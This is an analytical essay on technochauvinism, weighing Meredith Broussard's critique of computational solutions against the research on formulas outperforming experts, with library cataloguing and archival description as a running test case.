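# Technochauvinism: the assumption that computational tools are always the best approach, and its critics

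## What technochauvinism means, and what cataloguers and archivists do

Technochauvinism is the belief that technological solutions are always better than human or social ones. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and New York University professor who started out as a software developer, coined the word in *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), a book on what computers can and cannot do. In a New Humanist interview that year, she defined it as "the assumption that technology is always the solution".

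In the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, Broussard said she invented the term because English had no word for the bias of people who assume that the technological solution is the best one. Her years in the software world had taught her not to assume this. She intended the echo of male chauvinism and linked it to her experience as a woman of colour in a mostly white and male industry. In the same conversation she described herself as "pro-technology". When The Verge (2018) asked her for the opposite of technochauvinism, she answered "realism".

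### Three claims in one word

A single counterexample would refute the literal claim that computational tools are always the best approach. Broussard offers a toddler's board book, which needs no power and can withstand some drool. Few people would defend the literal claim. People instead hold and act on some mixture of three narrower claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

One technochauvinist claim is that technology gives better results. Broussard, in *Splitting the Cookie* (2023), an essay adapted from her later book *More than a Glitch*, described a bias that "considers computational solutions to be superior to all other solutions". A fair test of this claim needs a stated task, a stated measure of success, and someone doing the same task without the computational tool. The answer can vary by task, and it can change over time because a result for the software of 2018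 does not carry over to the software of 2026.

Technochauvinism also holds that computers are "more objective, more unbiased, more neutral" than people, Broussard said in getAbstract's *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*. In *Splitting the Cookie*, she described this as a notion that usually accompanies the belief. The looser link seems right, because computers could produce better results without being more objective, and the reverse. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is consistent, which is a virtue in a catalogue, but it may be consistently repeating a slant in the records it learned from. Someone who thinks a program is slanted might still prefer it because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

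The remaining claim is that technology should be the default, and anyone who wants a person to do the work must argue for it. Broussard told New Humanist that society had started "blindly assuming" it should use computers for everything, and in an interview with the advisory firm Lighthouse3 she spoke of the common assumption that technology is "the first and best solution". An accuracy test alone cannot settle this claim, because a library director could admit that software often does worse than staff and still automate first, restoring staff only where readers complain. To find out whether institutions behave this way, one has to look at how they make decisions and what reasons they give.

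Broussard's own position rejects the default in both directions. She recommends "using the right tool for the task", which is sometimes a computer.

Some critics reject the contrast between people and technology that underlies the term. *Is It “Techno-Chauvinist” and “Anti-Humanist” to Believe in the Transformative Potential…*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, calls the contrast between technological and "people-based" solutions a "nonsensical dichotomy", because people create technologies to solve problems. This is a good point against the loosest wording of the belief, since board books and drawers of catalogue cards are technologies too. It is much weaker when applied to computation, because a person who reads a case and decides it is doing something different from a program that produces the decision, even though people wrote the program.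 Broussard would agree that people create technologies. In her view, the claim that computers are better than humans is really a claim that the people who program them are better than other humans.

### Neighbouring terms

The Mercatus Center also treats technochauvinism as a new name for older ideas. The terms overlap a lot, but the older ones refer to different things.

The closest predecessor of technochauvinism is the "technological fix". Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined that term in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg asked how far engineers could get round a social problem by turning it into a technical one, for instance by taking the salt out of seawater instead of persuading people to use less water. This is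 a strategy for particular problems, and Weinberg conceded that such fixes tend to replace one social problem with another and that technology "will never replace social engineering". Johnston also finds a more contentious claim in Weinberg's work, that technical solutions may be innately superior, which is close to technochauvinism.

Solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term, means treating social problems as if each had a neat technical fix. In the extract from his 2013 book that Policy Options published, Morozov mainly objects to how solutionists define problems, because the inefficiency or ambiguity they want to remove may be useful. He insisted that his argument went beyond the proverb that everything looks like a nail to someone with a hammer. Broussard used the same proverb to explain technochauvinism to New Humanist, and she objects mostly to the choice of tool. Other writers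 blur the two concepts. Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, described technochauvinism as a seemingly blind belief that technology can solve any problem. That differs from assuming technology is always the best approach, since a tool may be able to solve a problem and still be the worse choice.

Technological determinism is a theory about what drives history. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines it as the belief that technology "evolves autonomously and determines social outcomes", though a determinist may deplore those outcomes. General optimism about technology is broader and milder than technochauvinism. Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* describes it as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Someone can hold that view because of vaccines and still want a teacher, rather than software, to mark essays. A technochauvinist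 doesn't need grand hopes for technology either. Broussard told The Verge that she doubts executives have a better world in mind when they decide to use technology.

Automation bias arises later than technochauvinism, when somebody has already chosen the method and a user is looking at its output. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe it as favouring an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when more accurate information contradicts it. A cataloguer who argued against buying a piece of software can still accept its wrong suggestion when busy.

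### Cataloguing a book

The American Library Association's review of *Artificial Unintelligence* recommended the book to librarians, among others. Librarians have a practical interest in the dispute because much of their work is making small decisions that somebody might hand to a machine.

Cataloguing means making the records people use to find and identify library items. Each record consists of metadata, which is structured information about the item, such as its title, author, date and subject. An invented example of an item is the book *The Long Furrow* by Ann Smith, a history of the Women's Land Army, which sent British women to work on farms during the Second World War.

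The cataloguer copies much of the record from the book itself, including the title, author's name, publisher and date. The cataloguer also notes the number of pages and adds the ISBN, which identifies the edition. Anyone with the book in hand can check these entries in a minute.

Even the author's name takes some thought. Many people called Ann Smith have written books, so the cataloguer has to work out which one wrote this book and enter the agreed form of her name, perhaps with a middle name or year of birth, so that readers can find her work separately from the others'. If she also writes novels under a pen name, someone has to decide which name goes on which record and how to connect them.

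The cataloguer next does subject analysis, which means working out what the book is about before choosing any terms for it. The title *The Long Furrow* could belong to a farming manual or a volume of poems. Cataloguers rarely have time to read a whole book, so they look at the contents page, the introduction and the cover text. They have to decide whether this book is mainly about women, farming or the war, and whether its one long chapter on prisoners of war deserves its own entry. The Library of Congress's rule of thumb is to provide a heading for a topic that takes up at least a fifth of the work, but the cataloguer still has to decide what counts as a topic.

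After deciding what a work is about, the cataloguer records the subject using a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved terms that keeps works on one topic under one name. Authors write "the Second World War", "World War II" and "the war against Hitler", and a reader who searched for only one of these phrases would miss the books that use another. English-language cataloguing mostly relies on the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), where the term for this war is "World War, 1939-1945" and cross-references lead to it from the other names.

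Cataloguers can narrow a main term by adding subdivisions. One plausible heading for Smith's book is "World War, 1939-1945—Women—Great Britain". Such a heading can have the right main term but the wrong subdivisions, or be correct in every part and still be a poor choice for the book.

### Describing a box of letters

Now suppose a family gives the county archive a shoebox of ninety letters that a Land Army volunteer wrote home from a farm. The box has no title page, author statement or publication date, and no other library holds a copy whose record the archivist could borrow.

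Archival description records what a body of records contains, who made it and why. Archivists usually describe items in groups, because writing a separate record for each of ninety letters would take days, and because the letters make more sense together. Archivists too can copy some details from the items, such as dates, postmarks, addresses and signatures. But one letter might be dated only "Tuesday", and most might be signed "Your loving Peg". The archivist then has to infer the year from a remark about the harvest or the bombing, and make up a title, perhaps "Letters from Margaret Hall to her mother, 1941–1945".

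A good description should also give the letters' provenance, meaning who created and kept them, and in what circumstances. Peg's mother kept this set, which is why it contains only Peg's half of the correspondence. Perhaps an aunt burned the letters about a love affair. A researcher who didn't know this could draw the wrong conclusion from a four-month gap in the letters, and would find nothing in the box to correct it. The archivist would learn about the burning, if at all, by talking to the family.

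The archivist also has to judge what is significant. Suppose three of the letters mention in passing that Italian prisoners worked on the same farm. Peg thought little of it, but a historian might travel a long way to read those letters, and will probably never hear of them if the description leaves them out. The archivist has to guess what strangers will want decades from now, and has only a paragraph or two for the description.

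Names are harder here than with the book. The envelopes read "Mrs Arthur Hall". If the archivist copies that form, Peg's mother enters the catalogue under her husband's name, and someone has to search other records to find her own. Peg may also have used a word for the prisoners that an archivist today would not choose. The archivist can quote, replace or explain it, and copying more carefully does not help with that decision.

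### Why this work tests the belief

Software can now attempt every one of these entries, for both the book and the box. Cataloguing and description are a good test of technochauvinism because the same short record requires both copying and judgement. If technology always gives better results, software should do better than people on the subject, the significance and the names as well as on the title and the date. Broussard's view that people should choose the tool to suit the task implies that the better method should vary by entry.

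Much of the work can also be checked, unlike most arguments about computers and society. A reviewer can check whether a date is on the title page, and whether a heading appears in LCSH or follows its rules for adding subdivisions. Judging whether the heading suits the book is harder. The usual method is to compare it with the one an experienced cataloguer chose, but two good cataloguers could easily choose differently for *The Long Furrow*, so a low score may partly reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. The description of the letters is even harder to check, because some of the facts needed were never in the box.

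## Broussard's case against technochauvinism

Broussard starts from the premise that computers calculate. They are very good at "completing mathematical tasks quickly, over and over", she told New Humanist, and programmers have found ways to turn many other tasks into mathematics. Face recognition software, for example, does sums on a grid of pixels. But she doesn't think everything can become mathematics, and she thinks social problems are an especially bad fit. Heath's (2021) review for a communication journal, *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, treats this argument as the foundation of the 2018 book.

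Broussard's simplest example, which she described to getAbstract, is a childhood quarrel over the last cookie. A computer would give each child 50%. But a real cookie breaks into a big half and a small half, so she would take the big half and let her little brother choose what to watch on television that evening, and he would agree that this was fair. She concludes that computers "can only solve for mathematical fairness".

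The conclusion that some class of problems is permanently beyond computers is too strong. A program could handle the trade if somebody told it about the television. It gets the answer wrong because whoever set the problem mentioned only one cookie and two children, while the children knew what else was in the house. Such failures are common and would matter a great deal for a box of old letters, but they depend on what information people give the machine.

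Broussard's argument is stronger when it concerns data. In *Investigating AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis about her own books, she recalls a kindergarten class that counts all the pockets in the room every week. The children are still learning to count, so the total is always slightly off. She thinks every dataset is a bit like this, because people decide what to count and then make mistakes counting it. In *Meredith Broussard's 'Artificial Unintelligence'*, Altschuler found the book over the top in places but said its most valuable lesson was that people construct all data.

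Broussard traces the belief that computers can do everything to a small and uniform group. She told the Los Angeles Times that Silicon Valley's politics descend from the communes, whose believers tried the same ideas again in cyberspace after the communes failed. She says affluent white libertarian men still control the industry. Heath says two habits protect this culture from doubt: people assume that an expert in one field is an expert in all of them, and they share praise for new technology while shunning its critics.

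The group's blind spots then affect its products. Broussard's example is a soap dispenser whose sensor responds to a light-skinned hand and to a white paper towel, but not to a dark-skinned hand. She told New Humanist that she had "no problem believing" that nobody with dark skin had worked on it. This is a reasonable guess about the team, but the failure shows only that nobody tested the dispenser properly or acted on the results. A company could prevent that by hiring different people or by requiring the test.

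Broussard finally argues that people accept poor systems because they have "stopped demanding that our technology actually work", in the words of her page for the book. The lift in her building takes her to the wrong floor a few times a month, despite years of expert maintenance. A more serious example is One Laptop per Child, a scheme to supply cheap laptops to schoolchildren in poor countries. Its planners discovered that many rural pupils had no electricity at home, so they added a hand crank. Teachers still had no lesson plans in their own languages, and pupils used the laptops to watch films. Broussard also describes a school district that was short of bus drivers and bought an algorithm to redraw the routes, when it could have raised the drivers' pay. Some children then spent hours on the bus.

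None of these stories relies on a limit to what computers can do. Faster laptops or better route software would not have solved the lack of teacher training or drivers, so this part of the case does not weaken as software improves. But Broussard chose the failures, so her examples don't show how often people make bad technology purchases. Altschuler complains that she should also have examined some of the benefits of digital technology.

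### Counting textbooks in Philadelphia

The book's chapter on schools developed from an article for The Atlantic in which Broussard (2014) wrote that she had tried to use big data to help repair her local public schools and "failed". She wanted to know whether Philadelphia's schools had the books that pupils needed to prepare for the state's standardised tests, and what it would cost to fill the gaps. No existing software could answer this, so she built a program called Stacked Up. It was a variation on an expert system, an older type of AI in which programmers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules.

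Broussard found that the companies behind the most important tests also published textbooks containing many of the answers, and that poor districts couldn't afford the books. Philadelphia's textbook budget for one school year was $0 per student, according to Philly Mag's *Why Philly Students Can’t Win on Standardized Tests*. The average school had only 27% of the books in the recommended curriculum, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Article in The Atlantic on Standarized Testing and Education Inequality*. Heath also describes new books sitting unopened in closets because nobody had kept the book records up to date.

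Broussard uses the case to argue that a database is only as good as the people who maintain it, and that a cheap old tool, a book in a child's hands, can work better than an expensive new one. The closets are good evidence for the point about databases, because when a school's records omit a book, as when a library's catalogue does, readers go without something the institution has already paid for.

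The evidence on the effect of books is weaker, because schools that lack books usually lack other things as well. A link between books and test scores therefore does not establish how much additional books would raise scores. Broussard credits the software with helping her uncover the shortage, but good data was not enough to repair the schools.

### Predicting who survived the Titanic

Broussard uses data on the Titanic's passengers to demonstrate machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions. Her model predicted who survived with 97% accuracy from details such as sex, age and fare class, according to Insurance Journal's *Taming Technochauvinism and Accepting Computers Don’t Always Get Things Right* (2018). The fare was the most important factor in the model. The price of a ticket couldn't itself save anyone, so it presumably helped the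 prediction because it was correlated with other things, such as the position of a cabin.

Broussard then considers two passengers who jumped from the sinking ship. What happened to them depended on how far they jumped, which the data left out. She argues that no statistical prediction can be 100% accurate, because human beings are not statistics. This is true, but it does little to favour people over computers, since nobody could have predicted the jumps from a passenger list. A fair test would give a person the same list and compare their mistakes with the computer's.

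Broussard's stronger argument is about how people might use the model. An insurer could cite it to justify charging first-class passengers less for travel insurance, which she calls absurd because it would penalise people for not being rich. Even if the model were perfect, the insurer would still have to decide whether the price was fair. An insurer could set the same unfair prices without a computer, but the model's 97% accuracy may make it look as if nobody chose them.

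### Bias that comes from the design

In *More than a Glitch* (2023), Broussard focuses more on the people whom software harms. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much* (2023) describes her view that applying AI to deep-rooted social problems is already having disastrous results. The book's title refers to programmers' distinction between a glitch, a passing blip they can ignore, and a bug, a lasting fault worth fixing. People who find racism, sexism or ableism in software tend to treat it as a glitch. Broussard argues that it is often part of the design, in which case the system will keep producing it even when it works as intended.

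Broussard's clearest example is a formula that doctors used to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked. A patient whose score fell to 20 could join the waiting list for a donor kidney. The formula included a multiplier that raised the scores of Black patients, on the theory that Black people have more muscle, a claim she calls untrue and racist. The arithmetic was always correct, but because of the multiplier, a Black patient joined the list later than a white patient with the same test results.

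Broussard told getAbstract that racism built into a technological system becomes "impossible to see and almost impossible to eradicate". Yet activists, patients and doctors got this formula changed while her book was in copy-editing. They could do so because anyone could read the multiplier. Critics would have had a much harder job if thousands of doctors had each made a private allowance for race. Being open to inspection is an advantage of written rules over individual judgement, although the advantage is smaller for AI systems that learn patterns from data, because nobody writes those patterns down.

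Learned patterns can also reinforce themselves. Broussard points out that crime statistics record where police made arrests, so software trained on them sends officers back to neighbourhoods they already police heavily. The officers make more arrests there, and those arrests are added to the data the software learns from.

Broussard does not think better data would make every algorithm acceptable. Police arrested an innocent Michigan man, Robert Williams, after facial recognition software found a partial match between his driving licence photo and video of a theft from a Detroit shop. Broussard accepts that training such software on more varied faces would make it more accurate. She still thinks police should not use it, because they would continue to use it mostly on poorer communities and communities of colour. She also objects to the algorithm that the International Baccalaureate used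 in 2020 to predict grades for exams that students never sat.

However, bias in one device, such as a soap dispenser, is not evidence of bias in another. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* investigated a claim in The Atlantic that driverless cars are less able to detect people of colour, and concluded that it "appears to be entirely false".

### The AI and the breast scans

Broussard learned that she had breast cancer after a routine mammogram in late 2019, and later noticed a note in her medical chart that an AI had read the scan. After she recovered, she ran her scans through an open-source detection program to see whether it would find the cancer that had been obvious to her doctor.

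At first the program failed. According to Advisory Board (2023), the image's resolution was too low, and the file stored the scan in colour, which the program could not use, even though it looked black and white. Broussard then got the high-resolution originals from her hospital, and the program marked the correct area and gave it a score of 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is not a percentage chance of cancer. Krzysztof Geras, one of the program's developers, called 0.213 "really high" and recalled that the threshold for concern was somewhere below 0.2.

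The AI found Broussard's cancer, but she was underwhelmed. In Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions* (2023), she explained that she had expected something like a doctor's diagnosis, based on her whole medical record, but got a red box for a doctor to follow up. She was optimistic about AI that assists doctors but thought it unrealistic that AI would replace them. She told Vo that cancer detection software had existed since the 1990s and still wasn't good enough to replace doctors.

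An experiment on one patient can't settle the matter. Broussard knew that she had cancer, so her experiment could not show how often the program raises false alarms, and she did not compare it with radiologists on a larger set of scans. Her account is more useful for showing how much the result depended on people, who had to find the right file and set the threshold. The makers of such systems must choose between missing more cancers and alarming more healthy people. Broussard approves of the cautious setting, though she notes that it sends some people into "a spiral of testing".

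### People and computers together

Broussard thinks the right tool for many tasks is a combination of people and computers. In Heath's summary of the book, the two do better together, each playing to its strengths, than either does alone.

Promoters of expert systems in the 1980s hoped to replace doctors and lawyers, but human knowledge proved too complex for a simple set of rules, Broussard writes in *Investigating AI*. Her own programs leave the conclusions to a reporter. One of them, Bailiwick, held 94.2 million records about US campaign finance by January 2017 and displayed them in ways that might suggest story ideas. At one of her talks, an editor in the audience opened it on a laptop, found a story about politicians' travel expenses and assigned a writer to it before the questions were over.

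Broussard also told getAbstract that computer systems need constant and expensive upkeep, and that sometimes "it's easier to just have a human system". Her experience with Bailiwick supports this argument. She shut it down in mid-2017, when the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data. An institution that compares the purchase price of software with years of salaries will miss the cost of upkeep.

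One editor's success is weak evidence that people and computers do better together. A person who checks a machine's work improves it only if they catch more errors than they introduce. That depends on the task and how much time the person has.

### Broussard on generative AI

Broussard wrote *Artificial Unintelligence* when generative AI was at an early stage. By 2023 she was answering questions about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. She told Vo they were "nifty" and fun for the first twenty minutes, and that she was willing to believe they were useful for something but didn't yet know what.

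Broussard also objected that LLMs were stuck in the past, because the free version of ChatGPT relied on text that ended in September 2021. The interview's editor added a note that a paid version would soon have access to a search engine, so part of her objection was already becoming outdated when it was published. Her objection still holds up better where it concerns the attitudes to race, gender and disability found in old text, which a program could pick up by learning from old catalogue records.

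For *Investigating AI*, Broussard tested NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents, in October 2024 by asking it to summarise each chapter of her 2018 book. She judged the first summaries close to adequate but found the set boring and repetitive, and the footnote links led to unrelated passages. She was particularly interested in one mistake, where the summary described her "kindergarten pocket data collectors", children who count pockets, as collecting pocket money. She attributes this to language models choosing the statistically most likely next word, since "money" follows "pocket" much more often than "data" does. She concluded that generative AI has a long way to go "in generating anything but mediocre prose".

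Broussard's explanation is plausible, but her evidence came from Google Trends, which measures what people search for, not what a model was trained on. She also tested only one tool, which ran Gemini 1.5, a model several generations old by late 2026. She judged the summaries on liveliness as well as accuracy, and admits that she prefers her own because she wrote them. A summary in a library catalogue can be dull without harming anyone. The mistake about pocket money would be more serious there, because a reader who had not seen the book would have no reason to doubt it.

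Broussard returned to the subject in April 2026 on The Tech Humanist Show's podcast *More Than A Glitch*. The topics included using the right tool for the task, generative AI's false statements, the environmental impact of data centres, and how responsibility for a system can be spread so widely that nobody is accountable. Better models might reduce the false statements, but they would not by themselves make anyone accountable, and they could well need more data centres.

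### Driverless cars in 2018 and 2026

Broussard's firmest and most easily checked predictions are about driverless cars. She writes that her first ride in one, in 2007, almost killed her in a Boeing car park. In the introduction to her 2018 book, she accepted that the technology had improved a lot since then, but said that it "fundamentally doesn't work as well as a human brain" and promised to explain why a self-driving school bus is "guaranteed to crash". Altschuler read her as insisting that such cars will never be safe.

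In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Broussard responded with an article for The Atlantic, reprinted as Nextgov's *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See* (2018). She explained that a driverless car locates itself by GPS, detects obstacles by bouncing laser beams off them, and uses cameras to follow lane markings and recognise signs. Then she listed what could go wrong:

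- The car can't follow lane markings that have worn away, as they have on many New York streets.
- Rain, snow and dust scatter the laser beams.
- A sticker on a stop sign can defeat the image recognition.
- A jammer that costs about $50 can block the GPS signal.
- To save processing power, the car predicts the paths only of things that are already moving, so it can't react in time if a parked fire engine suddenly pulls out.

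Every trial so far, she added, had needed a driver and an engineer on board.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers every day with nobody at the wheel, although Broussard told New Humanist in 2018 that the technology had not improved enough "for everyday use". Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on 2 September that the service had reached 14 cities. Since 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites the California regulator's figure of 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day.

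The ride counts leave some items on her list unresolved. They don't show whether the cars crash less often than human drivers, and the September launch in Denver, one of the new cities, doesn't show whether they can drive in snow.

The "guaranteed to crash" claim looks much worse. Broussard imagined a truck with a GPS jammer pulling up beside a driverless taxi at high speed, and concluded that the taxi "is going to crash". But she also said the car has lasers and cameras, so it would not necessarily be helpless without GPS. It is also hard to see how a company could run 51,000 rides a day in one state if every passing jammer caused a wreck.

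Some optimists were just as wrong. In a 2018 clip shown by Retro Report, Elon Musk predicted that by the end of the following year self-driving would cover "essentially all modes of driving" and be at least 100 to 200% safer than a person. Steven Shladover, a research engineer at Berkeley, came much closer in the same programme when he predicted a "long, slow slog" that would start in simpler environments and gradually move to more complicated ones.

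Broussard mistook the engineering problems of 2018 for limits on computers. Nobody had yet turned driving into reliable calculation, but she had said herself that people keep finding ways to do this with new tasks. She should therefore have been wary of using the word "guaranteed", and of saying in the Titanic chapter that there are "some things machines will never learn". Anyone who says in 2026 that software cannot catalogue a book should be wary for the same reason.

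The parts of Broussard's case that have lasted are that records go out of date unless somebody maintains them, software costs money long after the purchase, and an accurate system is not necessarily fair. None of these points depends on what computers can't do. Broussard (2019) made a similar argument about cars in *The trolley problem*, asking whom the technology serves and quoting a Mercedes manager on whom a car should protect: "Save the one in the car." Few crashes offer such a clear choice, but people at the company decide how much risk a car may impose on pedestrians, and a good safety record would not give pedestrians a say in that decision.

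Broussard also argued in 2018 that public transport would be a simpler answer to traffic, and that technologists avoid it because it takes years of work with government. Waymo's growth does not refute this. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and an empty car takes up as much of the road as a full one. Ordinary taxis also run empty between fares, so the figure doesn't prove that driverless cars are worse than taxis.

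## The case for trusting computation over human judgement

Decades before Broussard built her Titanic model, psychologists used school records and parole files to compare experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were usually at least as accurate. Those tests are the best evidence for trusting computation over judgement, although some of the methods that beat the experts could be worked out by hand.

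### Meehl's comparison of experts and formulas

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He wanted to know the best way to make predictions from facts about a person. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over and forms a view, while statistical prediction uses a formula or a table of past cases.

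Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of a study of 162 students who entered the university in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades from their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same information plus several other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For the women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades and the clerk's had 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For the men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the clerk. Meehl called this a draw, which means the counsellors' extra information and work did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

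In a 1928 study of prisoners on parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were in each man's favour. When this tally predicted that a man would succeed on parole, it was right 76% of the time, a little worse than two prison psychiatrists, who were right 85% and 80% of the time. But when it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also rate a man as doubtful, so they may have avoided some of the hardest cases.

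Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the predictions of formulas and experts, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and that he often knew little about how good the experts were.

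### The count in 2000

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, brought together the studies that had appeared since the 1920s. On average, they found, formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had already given the score for the same 136 studies:

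| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Expert clearly better | 8 | 6% |

A clear win meant a difference of roughly 60% correct versus 50%. Grove and colleagues put the formula's share of wins at between 33% and 47%, depending on the method of analysis, and the table shows the top of that range.

The tasks included diagnosing illnesses, choosing treatments, and predicting violence, job performance, bankruptcies and the winners of football games. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula, and more. Years of experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information.

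This is strong evidence that formulas are often better, but not that they always are, since they clearly won fewer than half of the comparisons. The researchers could also include only tasks whose results could be scored, so any work where experts excel but nobody can measure it would be missing from the table.

### Why simple formulas win

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how little a formula needs in order to compete. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, considers two applicants to graduate school. One scored 750 on the entrance test and had an average undergraduate grade of 3.3. The other scored 680 and had an average grade of 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be silly, because the test score would swamp the grades. But Dawes says that serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and between 3.0 and 4.0 in their grades, so one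 can work out how far up each range an applicant comes, as a percentage, and average the two:

| | Test | Grades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 83 | 30 | 57 |
| Second applicant | 60 | 70 | 65 |

The second applicant wins, and would still win unless the test counted for more than about 63% of the total. But a professor might count the test as half the total in the morning and 70% in the afternoon without noticing the change. In the afternoon, the first applicant would win by 67 to 63. Either weighting might be reasonable, but the professor would have made opposite decisions on identical facts. A formula would give the same answer both times. If that answer were wrong, someone could at least find the fault and correct it for every applicant.

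Experts do seem to lose accuracy in this way. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality tests whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. He then worked out the weights each psychologist seemed to give the test scores, and applied those weights consistently. Dawes reports that this imitation was more accurate than the psychologist for 26 of the 29, though the gain was small. The psychologists' particular weights added little, since weights that Dawes and a colleague picked at random did about as well as the imitations, provided that each factor counted in the right direction.

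Equal weights worked even better. At the University of Illinois, 80 students predicted the grades of 90 other students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Giving the ten facts equal weight produced a correlation of 0.60, and none of the students beat it. Dawes's best-known example, from the University of Oregon, is weaker evidence. Equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that staff later gave to graduate students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee, but the committee's figure comes from only 23 students.

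Equal weights also beat weights chosen to fit the data at Oregon, where the fitted formula scored 0.38 on new students. Fitted weights can do worse because they also fit the accidents of a small sample. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases for each factor before trusting them. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites researchers' estimate that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of data before the supposedly optimal mixture reliably beat equal shares. He calls such simple methods "a surprisingly strong baseline", not the best method for everything, and Grove and Meehl got their best results from fitted weights.

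The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand over their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve", though they add that finding the formula takes some expertise. Dawes emphasises this point more because he thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted its features and rated how severe each case was. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had noted did predict survival when a formula combined them.

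This supports Broussard's view that people and computers can do better together, but with an unusual division of labour in which the doctors supplied the observations and the formula made the prediction. Many institutions instead have a person approve or change what the machine suggests, which may make predictions less accurate. In one of Meehl's studies, college counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was of borderline significance. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, raises the possibility that doctors who supervise today's medical AI could also make it less accurate.

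### Cost and reach

Formulas usually cost less than experts, so an institution has a good reason to use a formula even when it is only as accurate as an expert. Formulas were at least as accurate as experts in 128 of the 136 studies. Meehl calculated the staff time spent on a case conference at a veterans' hospital, where a team meets to discuss a patient. He estimated that reaching a decision this way cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

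But formulas are not always cheaper. Grove and Meehl also describe a commercial service that interpreted personality tests by computer for about $30 each. A psychologist on $30 an hour took 10 to 40 minutes to do the same job, and so cost less. The comparison also leaves out the upkeep that made Broussard close Bailiwick.

A different argument for computation is that it can cover more cases, even though experts do better work. An expert who can only reach a tenth of the cases does nothing for the rest. Burgess's tally gave an answer for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists left many undecided. By this argument, a library or archive with a large backlog may serve readers better with a middling description of everything than with a fine description of a tenth of it.

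Suppose an archive has 10,000 photographs and its staff have time to describe 1,000 of them, while software can describe them all. A careful description by staff lets 95% of the readers who need a photograph find it, and one by software lets 60% find it. If readers are equally likely to want any of the photographs, the staff's work helps 9.5% of readers and the software helps 60%.

If the staff know which photographs people want and pick the 1,000 that attract 70% of requests, their work helps 66.5% of readers, slightly more than the software does. Having the software describe the other 9,000 raises the total to 84.5%. The argument from reach is therefore a good reason to use software on material that nobody would otherwise describe, but a much weaker reason to take staff off material they would have described well. The argument also holds only if a poor description is merely less useful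 than a good one, when a false one could lead a historian to the wrong box or put a false claim in a book.

### Thierer's defence of technology

Adam Thierer makes a broader case in the Mercatus Center essay, rejecting the contrast between people and technology. He defines technology as applying knowledge to a task, so the first person to make a spark by striking two stones together was using technology and being thoroughly human. Burgess's tally fits this definition, and it worked because people who understood parole had chosen what to count.

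Thierer argues mainly from history. Hunger, poverty and early death were normal in the past that critics of technology sometimes long for, and people escaped them by trying new tools and keeping the ones that worked. Holding back a useful invention therefore harms people too, even if they are harder to see than the people harmed by a bad one.

This is a good answer to anyone who distrusts new technology in general, but it doesn't answer Broussard's objection to assuming in advance that technology will be better. A library can't learn from the history of farming whether a particular cataloguing program is any good. Thierer endorses the writer Andrew McAfee's complaint that some critics offer no evidence and expect people to believe them because they are on the side of humanity. The same complaint would apply to a company that expects people to buy its software because the company is on the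 side of progress.

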